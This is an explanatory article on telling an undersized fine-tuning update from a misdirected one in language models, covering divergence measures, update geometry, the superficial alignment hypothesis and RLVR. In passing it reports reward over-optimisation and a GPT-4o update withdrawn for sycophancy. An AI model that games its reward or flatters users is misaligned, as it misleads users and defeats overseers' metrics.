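# Telling too little change from wrong change in fine-tuned models

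## What does it mean for fine-tuning to change a model too little, or in the wrong way?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, teach it a specialist task, or remove an unwanted behavior. The tuned model may behave almost as it did before, or it may change a great deal without getting any better. These failures can look alike because the score the developer wanted to raise has hardly moved in either case. More training should help if the change was too small, but it adds to the damage if the change was in the wrong direction. To tell which has happened, researchers compare the model before and after tuning.

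### How post-training works

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, by training it to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and the dates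 of his two terms, then stops.

Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights after pretraining. Three methods matter here.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Its loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in each example answer, so training raises the probability of exactly those tokens.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and measures how much each answer's probability has changed since the start of training. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even while both answers become less probable.

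Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on its own answers. Lambert's *Lecture 5* gives the example of asking for the sum of the primes below 20. A program extracts the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests. Training samples many answers and shifts probability toward the ones that passed, so RLVR can only build on answers the model already produces some of the time.

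Real recipes chain these methods together. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Tülu 3 as going through SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. "Before tuning" is therefore ambiguous. Here, the starting model is the model just before the intervention in question, with weights θ₀. It is a base model only if pretraining was the only earlier stage. The tuned model, with weights θ₁, is the result of the intervention, and the update is the difference, Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀.

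### Where a change shows

The effect of fine-tuning can be measured in a model's weights, activations and output. The update to the weights has a length, |Δθ|, and a direction. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it turns a given text into a prediction. The output is the probabilities for the next token, and all of the model's behaviour comes from these. When an intended change in the output doesn't appear, or the output changes in the wrong way, the weights and activations can show why.

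The usual measure of how far the output moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of possible tokens or answers, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is the sum, over every possible x, of the logarithm of the ratio of x's two probabilities, weighted by P(x). It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so practitioners estimate it. Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains that they generate text with one model, score the tokens under both models, and subtract the log-probabilities.

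The order of P and Q matters because the weights in the sum come from P. Suppose P gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, while Q gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then D(P ‖ Q) is about 1.61, because P often produces an answer that is very unlikely under Q. D(Q ‖ P) is only about 0.64, because Q rarely produces that answer. If Q gave that answer a probability of zero, D(P ‖ Q) would be infinite, while D(Q ‖ P) would stay below 0.7.

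The order of the two models in a KL divergence determines what counts as a large change. D(tuned ‖ starting) is large when tuning added behaviour that the starting model would almost never show, while D(starting ‖ tuned) is large when tuning removed behaviour that used to be common. Training methods also differ in which order they use. Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing D(data ‖ model), which pushes the model to cover everything in the examples. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes D(model ‖ target), where the target is a version of the starting model that favours high-reward answers. This tends to concentrate probability on a few good answers.

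KL divergence, whichever order the two models are compared in, measures how much a model has changed but not whether it moved toward a goal. A model that became much more honest and one that became much more flattering can have the same divergence from their common starting point. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes size-only measures for this reason and proposes a signed difference in log-probability instead.

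### The faults, defined along a line

To speak of a right direction at all, one needs a goal. Let Ω be the goal score, a measure of the behaviour that the developers actually want, such as the share of unseen problems solved. It is a different thing from the training loss or the reward, which are only what the training procedure pushes on. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, treat such a score as a function of the weights, so that every setting of the weights has its own Ω, and then ask how Ω behaves along the straight line through the starting and the tuned model. Each point on that line has weights

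θ₀ + αΔθ

At α = 0 this is the starting model, and at α = 1 it is the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 apply less of the same change, and values above 1 apply more. Researchers can build and score models at any of these values without further training.

Each fault then corresponds to a different shape of the curve of Ω against α. The update was too small if Ω is still rising at α = 1 and later climbs well above its value there. It pointed in the wrong direction if no positive α raises Ω much above its starting value. It overshot if Ω rises at first but peaks before α = 1, so that a smaller update in the same direction would have been better.

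Near the start of the line, calculus gives a simple formula for the gain. The gradient ∇Ω is the direction in which the goal score rises fastest from θ₀, and its length |∇Ω| is how steeply it rises. To first order, the gain at α = 1 is

∇Ω·Δθ = |∇Ω| |Δθ| cos φ

where φ is the angle between the update and the gradient. This separates the two questions. |Δθ| is how much the model changed, and cos φ is how well the change was aimed: 1 for a perfect aim, 0 for an update at right angles to the goal, negative for one that makes things worse from the first step.

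The direction of a change can matter far more than its size. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered test items that a model failed and shifted the model's activations on each one halfway toward those produced by the clean version of the same item. This rescued 51.4% of the failures. Random shifts of the same length rescued 2.8%, and random shifts at right angles to the helpful one rescued 1.6%. The helpful direction was different for each item, so the result is not evidence of a single "success direction" that works for all of them.

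The formula holds only near θ₀, because the gradient describes the slope there and the slope changes as the weights move. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives the same expansion for the training loss, with an error term that grows as the square of the update's length. Doubling the update doubles the predicted gain but roughly quadruples the error.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested how large a weight change can be before the first-order prediction fails, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 100 factual statements. For each statement, the experiment moved the weights of a single layer along the gradient for the correct answer, then compared the real change in that answer's score with the predicted one. The two agreed almost perfectly up to a step of 0.001. At 0.01 the real change was about 89% of the predicted one. At 0.1 it was about 21%, and the prediction explained less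 than a fifth of the variation between statements. These particular step sizes mean little outside that layer and model. Adding the next term of the expansion, the curvature, does not fully solve the problem. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that a curvature-based prediction of the damage from fine-tuning also became looser as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, increased.

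### A worked example

A model with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show all the faults. Let the goal score be

Ω(x, y) = 10 − (x − 4)² − y²

The score forms a round hill with its top at (4, 0), where the score is 10. The starting model is at (0, 0) and scores −6. The gradient there is (8, 0), so the best direction is along x. Here are four possible updates.

| Update | First-order prediction | Actual score at α = 1 | Best score on the line | Fault |
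|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | −2 | −2.25 | 10, at α = 8 | Too little |
| (0, 2) | −6 | −10 | −6, at α = 0 | Wrong direction |
| (7, 0) | 50 | 1 | 10, at α ≈ 0.57 | Overshoot |
| (1, 3) | 2 | −8 | −4.4, at α = 0.4 | Mostly wrong direction |

The update (0.5, 0) points directly toward the top of the hill but is far too short. Enlarging it raises the score until it reaches eight times its original size. The update (0, 2) is at right angles to that direction, so any amount of it lowers the score. The update (7, 0) also points directly toward the top but goes three units past it; half of it would have scored 9.75. The first-order prediction for the full update is 50, which is impossible because the maximum score is 10. The first-order formula is inaccurate for steps this large.

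A single score for the tuned model cannot distinguish these cases. Updates of (1, 0) and (7, 0) both score 1, but the first needs to be four times as large and the second needs to be cut nearly in half.

The main problem with the update in the last row, (1, 3), is its direction, although it also meets the definition of an overshoot. The score rises at first, peaks before α = 1, and falls to −8 at the full update, which is worse than at the start. Shrinking the update to its best size only brings the score to −4.4, a gain of 1.6 out of a possible 16. A shorter update in the same direction, such as (0.1, 0.3), would look like too little change because its score is still rising at α = 1, but enlarging it also never gets the score above −4.4.

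Directions can therefore be wrong to different degrees. On a round hill like this one, rescaling a change that lies at an angle φ from the gradient can recover cos²φ of the possible gain. That share is half at 45 degrees, a tenth for (1, 3), which is about 72 degrees off, and zero at a right angle. Real goal scores are not round hills and will not follow this rule exactly, but the practical lesson still applies. How good a direction is depends on the highest score the curve reaches. The sign of the slope at the start is only weak evidence of that, as is a score that is still rising at the end.

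### What the line leaves out

A curve of Ω can show that an update went wrong without showing why. One common reason is that the training signal rewarded something other than the goal. Reward models, which developers train to imitate human judgements of quality, are a typical source of this problem. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the model gets better at what the reward measures, even on new examples, but the reward measures the wrong thing.

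*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied the gap between a reward model's score and human judgment in a controlled setting, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. This model labeled the data used to train a second reward model, and the paper tracked the first model's score as optimization raised the second's. No such substitute for human judgment exists outside the lab. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model validate nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics, and that although expert testers said the model "felt off", no evaluation before release tracked sycophancy.

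Shrinking such an update may limit the harm, but training again on the same reward will reproduce the problem. Enlarging it is risky because, as Zheng and colleagues warn, this also amplifies any spurious habits the update contains, such as a preference for long answers.

A change can also hold in some contexts and fail in others, and a single averaged Ω will hide this. Lambert cites a visual navigation experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on directions like north and east, then tested it on directions like left and right. Accuracy under the new wording was 80.8% before this training. It rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ordinary SFT on mathematics raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 points but lowered its score on an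 instruction-following test by almost 10.

Side effects of this kind are to be expected because, when the starting model's ability is already close to its best, the gradient is near zero. No direction then offers much gain, and the remaining curvature term can only lower the score. Updates also affect closely related text. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* compared the gradient for completing a factual statement with the gradient for completing its negation with the same word. If the model distinguished the statement from its negation, the two gradients should point in opposite directions. In Qwen3-4B they mostly pointed the same way, with an average cosine of 0.85. An update that makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is" will therefore tend to make it more probable after "The capital of France is not" as well. A goal score that included only the affirmative statements would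 show the improvement but miss the side effect.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The natural response to a disappointing run is to train longer or to raise the learning rate. For an update that was too small, this is the right repair. For one that overshot, it pushes the model further past the best point, and for one with a poor aim it mostly adds harm. (More training is not quite the same as a larger α, since further steps can also turn the update in a new direction. But if the data and the reward stay as they were, there is no particular reason to expect it to turn the right way.)

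*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the obvious diagnosis from one training run alone, that it changed the model too little, would have been wrong. The starting model was a web agent with 4 billion weights, which SFT had already taught to click, type and navigate through small test pages. It completed 49.1% of its tasks. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts. At a low learning rate, GRPO made no credible difference. The agent scored 52.7%, within the noise, and its top prediction on a fixed set of test states was the same as before. But a learning rate about three times higher reduced success to 33.3%, and doubling that rate reduced it to zero.

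The size of the weight change would not have given the right answer either. The run whose weights moved furthest, about twice as far as those of the damaged ones, had a KL penalty that kept its predictions near the starting model's, and it stayed at exactly 49.1%. The two damaged agents did differ in their activations. Gan and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a layer's activations use. In a late layer, it was about 9 in the starting model, about 1 in the agent that had got worse, and about 14 in the one that had collapsed. The two failures were therefore different in kind, even though the runs differed only in learning rate. In a larger version of the agent, with 8 billion weights, a similar fall in rank left the predictions mostly intact, so effective rank is not a general measure of whether a model is damaged.

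The problem was the tasks. GRPO learns from attempts in which the agent samples actions at random according to its probabilities. On these tasks, sampling succeeded only 32 to 38% of the time, while always taking the most probable action succeeded 49% of the time, so the samples contained no better behavior for the agent to learn. Gan and colleagues picked ten other tasks on which sampling beat always taking the most probable action, and used the same training recipe on them. The best run raised the success rate from 20% to 42%. Training at the low learning rate, which had seemed too low to have any effect, raised it by 12 to 18 points.

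## How small can a successful change be?

Whether an update is too small depends on how much change the goal requires. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much change post-training requires in general. A small change is normal for successful post-training if the base model already has nearly all the abilities of the finished assistant, but it is a warning sign if post-training has to build those abilities.

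A successful fine-tuning run can be "small" because it uses few training examples, alters few token predictions, changes only one part of the network, or takes few bits to describe. None of these is the same as the length of the update, |Δθ|. For example, a model trained many times on the same thousand examples can end up far from its starting weights.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which gave the debate its name. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment, the post-training that makes it an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is one part of the range of text the base model can already produce. Pretraining data includes quarrels, exam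 papers and patient explanations, and on this view tuning mostly steers the model toward the patient explanations. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues put together 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared one helpful style. They trained LIMA from a LLaMa model with 65 billion weights, using SFT alone. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

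In smaller experiments, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while simply adding more examples of the same kind seemed to do little. Perplexity, the usual measure of training progress, shows how badly a model predicts held-out text. It did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so Zhou and colleagues picked the final version by hand using 50 held-out prompts. A flat perplexity curve would therefore have been poor evidence about whether the model had changed enough.

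The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from asking people which answer they like better, and people like good style. LIMA did less well on a stricter test. After training on only 13 examples of declining harmful requests, it responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

### Few predictions change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning changes a model's output token by token. They had the tuned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's token fell among the base model's next tokens, ranked by probability. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

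Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. In three pairs of base and tuned models, built on Llama-2 and Mistral, only about 5 to 7% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens mostly reflected style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the two models' predictions grew more alike as an answer went on. The words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", a base model could continue with a fluent, correct answer.

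These percentages probably overstate how alike the two models are. The base model is always given the text that the tuned model has written so far, so it may predict the same tokens at every later step of an approach it would never have started. The count also weights a polite opening the same as a digit on which a whole calculation depends. A low share of shifted tokens can therefore accompany a large effect on the goal score.

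Lin and colleagues also tested URIAL, a method that leaves the weights unchanged. It puts a general instruction and three fixed example answers, 1,011 tokens in total, in front of each question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, while the officially tuned chat version averaged 4.47. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7b and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70b.

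URIAL prompts a base model without changing its weights, so Δθ is exactly zero. A base model's score without such a prompt can therefore badly understate what it can do, and a tuned model that only matches the well-prompted base model may have gained convenience more than ability. The result is mainly about chat, and Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

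### Changing only the last step

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A language model's last layer is a matrix, W, that turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. If f(x) stands for the activations that the rest of the network computes from text x, the scores are W f(x). Chen and colleagues kept f from the base model and trained only a correction to the matrix, ΔW, so that the scores became

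(W + ΔW) f(x)

They chose ΔW to minimize the KL divergence between the fully tuned model's predictions and those of the corrected base model. The correction can change which word the model picks but not how the earlier layers process the question. They define whatever it recovers as superficial.

| Test | Llama-2 size | Base model | Last layer changed | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
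| Grade-school mathematics, correct | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction recovered all of the safety gain and, on average, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. In one example of what it missed, a customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The corrected base model and the tuned model both laid out the problem step by step, but the corrected model gave a total of $894, while the tuned model gave the correct total of $694. The two totals differ by one digit, which Lin and colleagues would count as one position among many.

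The same comparison included Llama-2 models tuned on the LIMA examples. They improved slightly in mathematics, but the 7B model's harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63. Tuning on the small dataset had made the model more willing to answer questions, including harmful ones. This was a change in the wrong direction for safety, and it isn't clear that more of the same data would have fixed it.

### Style without ability

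Small datasets succeeded so quickly that it was easy to mistake style for ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models also copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the best-trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when sampled again, 83%.

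Factual accuracy, however, fell. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B base model scored 17, the imitator 10 and ChatGPT 31. Training the same base model on 6,000 synthetic examples written to resemble the test questions raised its score to 22. These examples worked better than broad imitation because they targeted the task. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as the broad imitation data grew, whereas more data should have helped if the problem had been too little change.

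Gudibande and colleagues still concluded that abilities come from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly helps a model extract what it already knows. They saw a better base model as the more promising way to close the gap with ChatGPT. They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly by imitation would take a dataset far closer in size to those used in pretraining.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected to the hypothesis itself. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

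P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each case. They then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Errors of format mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling as the data grew. So the hypothesis described style well and reasoning badly.

The clearest comparison used 1,000 training examples for each model. Llama-3 8B correctly answered 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, after training on the LIMA examples, and 46.5% after training on mathematics problems. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers side by side, it chose the less accurate LIMA-trained model's answer in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-trained model's in 0.24%.

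Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They fine-tuned on 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. The base model correctly answered 65% of direct questions about the events, but only 37% of questions that required combining an event with another fact. A model trained in multi-step reasoning before this fine-tuning reached 81% and 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add new facts to a model, but reasoning with those facts is harder than recalling them.

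A power law is consistent with both readings, however. If b were 5, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 would multiply the score by about 1.6. The first 1,000 would already have produced 63% of the final score, though the score would still be rising. Lambert interprets a similar curve this way in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post on the newsletter Interconnects. One mathematics dataset kept improving models up to 14.3 million examples, but most of the gain came early. Lambert still rejects the word "superficial", because post-training can change performance a great deal. For example, work on OLMoE, a small model, raised its average score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

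In his Interconnects post, Lambert describes post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out and strengthens useful behavior the base model already has. He admits that it is hard in practice to know when a skill is entirely new, since almost anything might appear somewhere in the pretraining data.

### Measuring the change in bits

Part of this disagreement arises because "knowledge", "capability" and "superficial" have no agreed measure, so studies have used different ones. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed a common measure, the length of a computer program, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

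They define a task T as a set of possible inputs with their probabilities, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Even the shortest program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic. The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count toward its length. The difference between these two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that conditional complexity is low for many complex tasks of practical interest, even at high performance.

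Nobody can compute the shortest program in general. Any working program does give an upper limit, though, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones in three ways, matching three older arguments for the hypothesis:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question. The weights stay as they are.
- **Data.** The program stores a compressed set of examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions.
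- **Weights.** The program stores a small add-on to the model's weights, trained beforehand.

The starting model does the compressing. A token to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes few bits to store. The count excludes standard software libraries and the work of finding the program.

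The resulting programs were very short. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, and well over half of those bits were the Python script that ran the model. A program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, stored examples for mid-length ones, and stored weights for the longest. Chen and colleagues' method of training only the last layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

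Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared a model at different stages of its training. With randomly initialized weights, the best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 1.1%. With pretrained weights it was 67.6%, but reaching that took about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, because the model was already near its best. Pretraining had made good performance reachable, and post-training had shortened the program needed to reach it. (GSM8K training material was part of the post-training data, which may explain some of this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran two further tasks to check.)

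### A settlement or a new definition?

Task complexity explains how both sides can be right about their own experiments. Reaching 72% may take half a kilobyte, while the last few points take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not improve much on 78.4% even with their largest programs. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that performance does not level off after a few examples.

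But the new definition leaves part of the original question open, because it sets no threshold for how short a program must be to count as superficial or how high a score must be to count as strong. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose these numbers, so they report the whole curve. This is reasonable, but it means that hardly any single result could refute the new form of the hypothesis. They also have no good estimate of how complex these tasks are without a model. The tasks are plausibly complex to begin with, but this remains an assumption.

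The longest programs pose a further problem because they could hold an entire retrained model without using the pretrained one. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each. No program tried on this version scored above 58.4%, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. For this model, at least, post-training did more than make an existing level of performance easier to reach.

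A short program can still produce a large change to the weights, or one that takes a lot of training to find. For example, it can store a few examples and train on them at a high learning rate, which moves the weights far. A compact add-on may also have taken a huge dataset to find, as in one set of experiments where the small stored add-ons came from training on all 395,000 available mathematics examples. So a half-kilobyte solution shows that little information was missing, but it doesn't show that a short or gentle training run would find it.

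I would say the result improves the question more than it answers it. Instead of asking whether post-training added anything, we can ask how much information was needed to reach this score, given the starting model.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same dispute is sharper for RLVR, which has produced large gains in mathematics and programming without showing the model any example solutions. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the starting models could already solve the same problems given more attempts.

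Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128. Measuring pass@k instead of pass@1 can also reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a starting model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, while the tuned model solves one of them 80% of the time and the other never. Tuning would then have raised average pass@1 from 5% to 40% but lowered average pass@128 from almost 100% to 50%.

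Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On mathematics tests, the RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that RLVR made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could widen that range.

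Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RLVR tends to stay within these limits. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the advantage

(rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If every answer in the group fails, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and so is every advantage. The problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time.

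Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. They picked 20 near the limit of what the model could solve, had a teacher model write solutions, did a little SFT on these, and then ran GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A small number of well-chosen examples can therefore extend what a model can solve, but the missing solutions came from the teacher, so this is not evidence that reward alone adds abilities.

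*ProRL* (2025) is stronger evidence for that. It reports a much longer run of reinforcement learning, on a wider set of reasoning tasks, for a model with 1.5 billion weights. On some of these tasks, the base model failed however many answers the researchers sampled, while the trained model succeeded every time. The length of training and the choice of tasks may explain much of the conflict with Yue and colleagues. Pretraining includes a great deal of mathematics, so RLVR has more existing ability to draw out in mathematics than on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

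The two results are also more compatible than they look, because "the base model cannot solve it" always means within some number of attempts. A model gives nearly every token some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Zero successes in 256 attempts shows only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. If the rate were one in a thousand, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and a long enough training run could build on those successes. Learning easier problems may also raise the success rate on harder ones. RLVR can plausibly add abilities gradually in these ways, but a short run on problems far out of the model's reach is unlikely to.

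### What to expect from a small change

A small change can be enough if the starting model can already do the task, either with a good prompt or in a few of many attempts. Tuning then only has to make that behavior reliable, which may take just a few hundred examples or a shift in a few tokens. Checking what the starting model can do also helps explain a failed run. If it succeeds with three examples in its prompt but the tuned model still fails, the cause is more likely wrong data or too little training than a lack of ability.

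If prompting and repeated sampling both fail, the starting model probably lacks something that the training has to supply. Adding an isolated fact takes little information, as the news-event experiment showed. Adding a broad ability such as multi-step reasoning takes much more, so an update that fails to add it may be too small rather than wrong. More RLVR on the same problems may not help, even at a higher learning rate, because those problems contribute little to the update. Easier problems or worked solutions would give the model something to learn from.

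## How far did the model's next-token predictions move, and where?

When a tuned model disappoints, the most direct way to see what training did is to give the starting model and the tuned model the same text and compare their predictions for each next token. Lin and colleagues compared the tokens' ranks, which are easy to interpret but coarse. If a token's probability rises from 51% to 99%, it ranks first both before and after training, so its rank doesn't change. Comparing the full distributions measures this change and gives a number for every position in the text.

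### Comparing two models on the same text

The comparison needs two sets of prompts, one that should call for the behavior that training aimed at and one that should not. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds to examine reasoning models that they had trained to recognize and refuse harmful requests. The trained model's predictions differed from the starting model's throughout the response on safety prompts, but hardly differed on general prompts. Pooling the two sets would have understated the change on safety prompts and overstated it on general ones.

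Each prompt then needs an answer. At every position in the answer, both models receive the prompt and all the preceding tokens. The tuned model produces a distribution P over the next token, and the starting model produces a distribution Q. Neither model generates text at this stage, so an early disagreement doesn't change the tokens they receive later.

The next step is to compute a divergence between P and Q at each position. KL divergence is a common choice, but Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS. It compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

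JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

Swapping P and Q doesn't change JS. JS also has a maximum of log 2, about 0.69, because M gives every token at least half the probability that P or Q gives it. KL has no maximum. In the earlier example with two answers, lowering Q's smaller probability from 0.01 to zero makes D(P ‖ Q) infinite but raises JS only from 0.19 to 0.22.

Zeros like this are common. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and sets the rest to zero. Researchers also often store only the highest probabilities at each position to save memory. KL may then be undefined at some positions, and an extreme value at another position can dominate the average.

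Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the probability of one goes from 50% to 60%, JS is about 0.005. If it goes from 50% to 90%, JS is about 0.10, which several papers use as the threshold for a large change. If it goes from 95% to 5%, JS is about 0.49.

JS also has a drawback when the tuned model is certain of a token that the starting model considered very unlikely. JS is close to its maximum whether the starting model gave that token one chance in a thousand or one in a billion, whereas D(P ‖ Q) is 6.9 in the first case and 20.7 in the second. KL is therefore more useful for checking whether a behavior is new. Cutting off the distributions can also hide changes. Meng and colleagues mostly used p = 0.7, so if one model gives a token 75% and the other gives it 99%, both distributions shrink to that single token and JS is exactly zero. They repeated the measurement with estimates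 of the full distributions and found the same overall pattern.

### Whose text should the models read?

The answers can come from the tuned model, the starting model or a third source, and the choice affects the result. There is a mathematical reason to use the tuned model's own answers. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is a sum of divergences at single tokens:

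D(tuned ‖ starting) = Σₜ E[ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) ]

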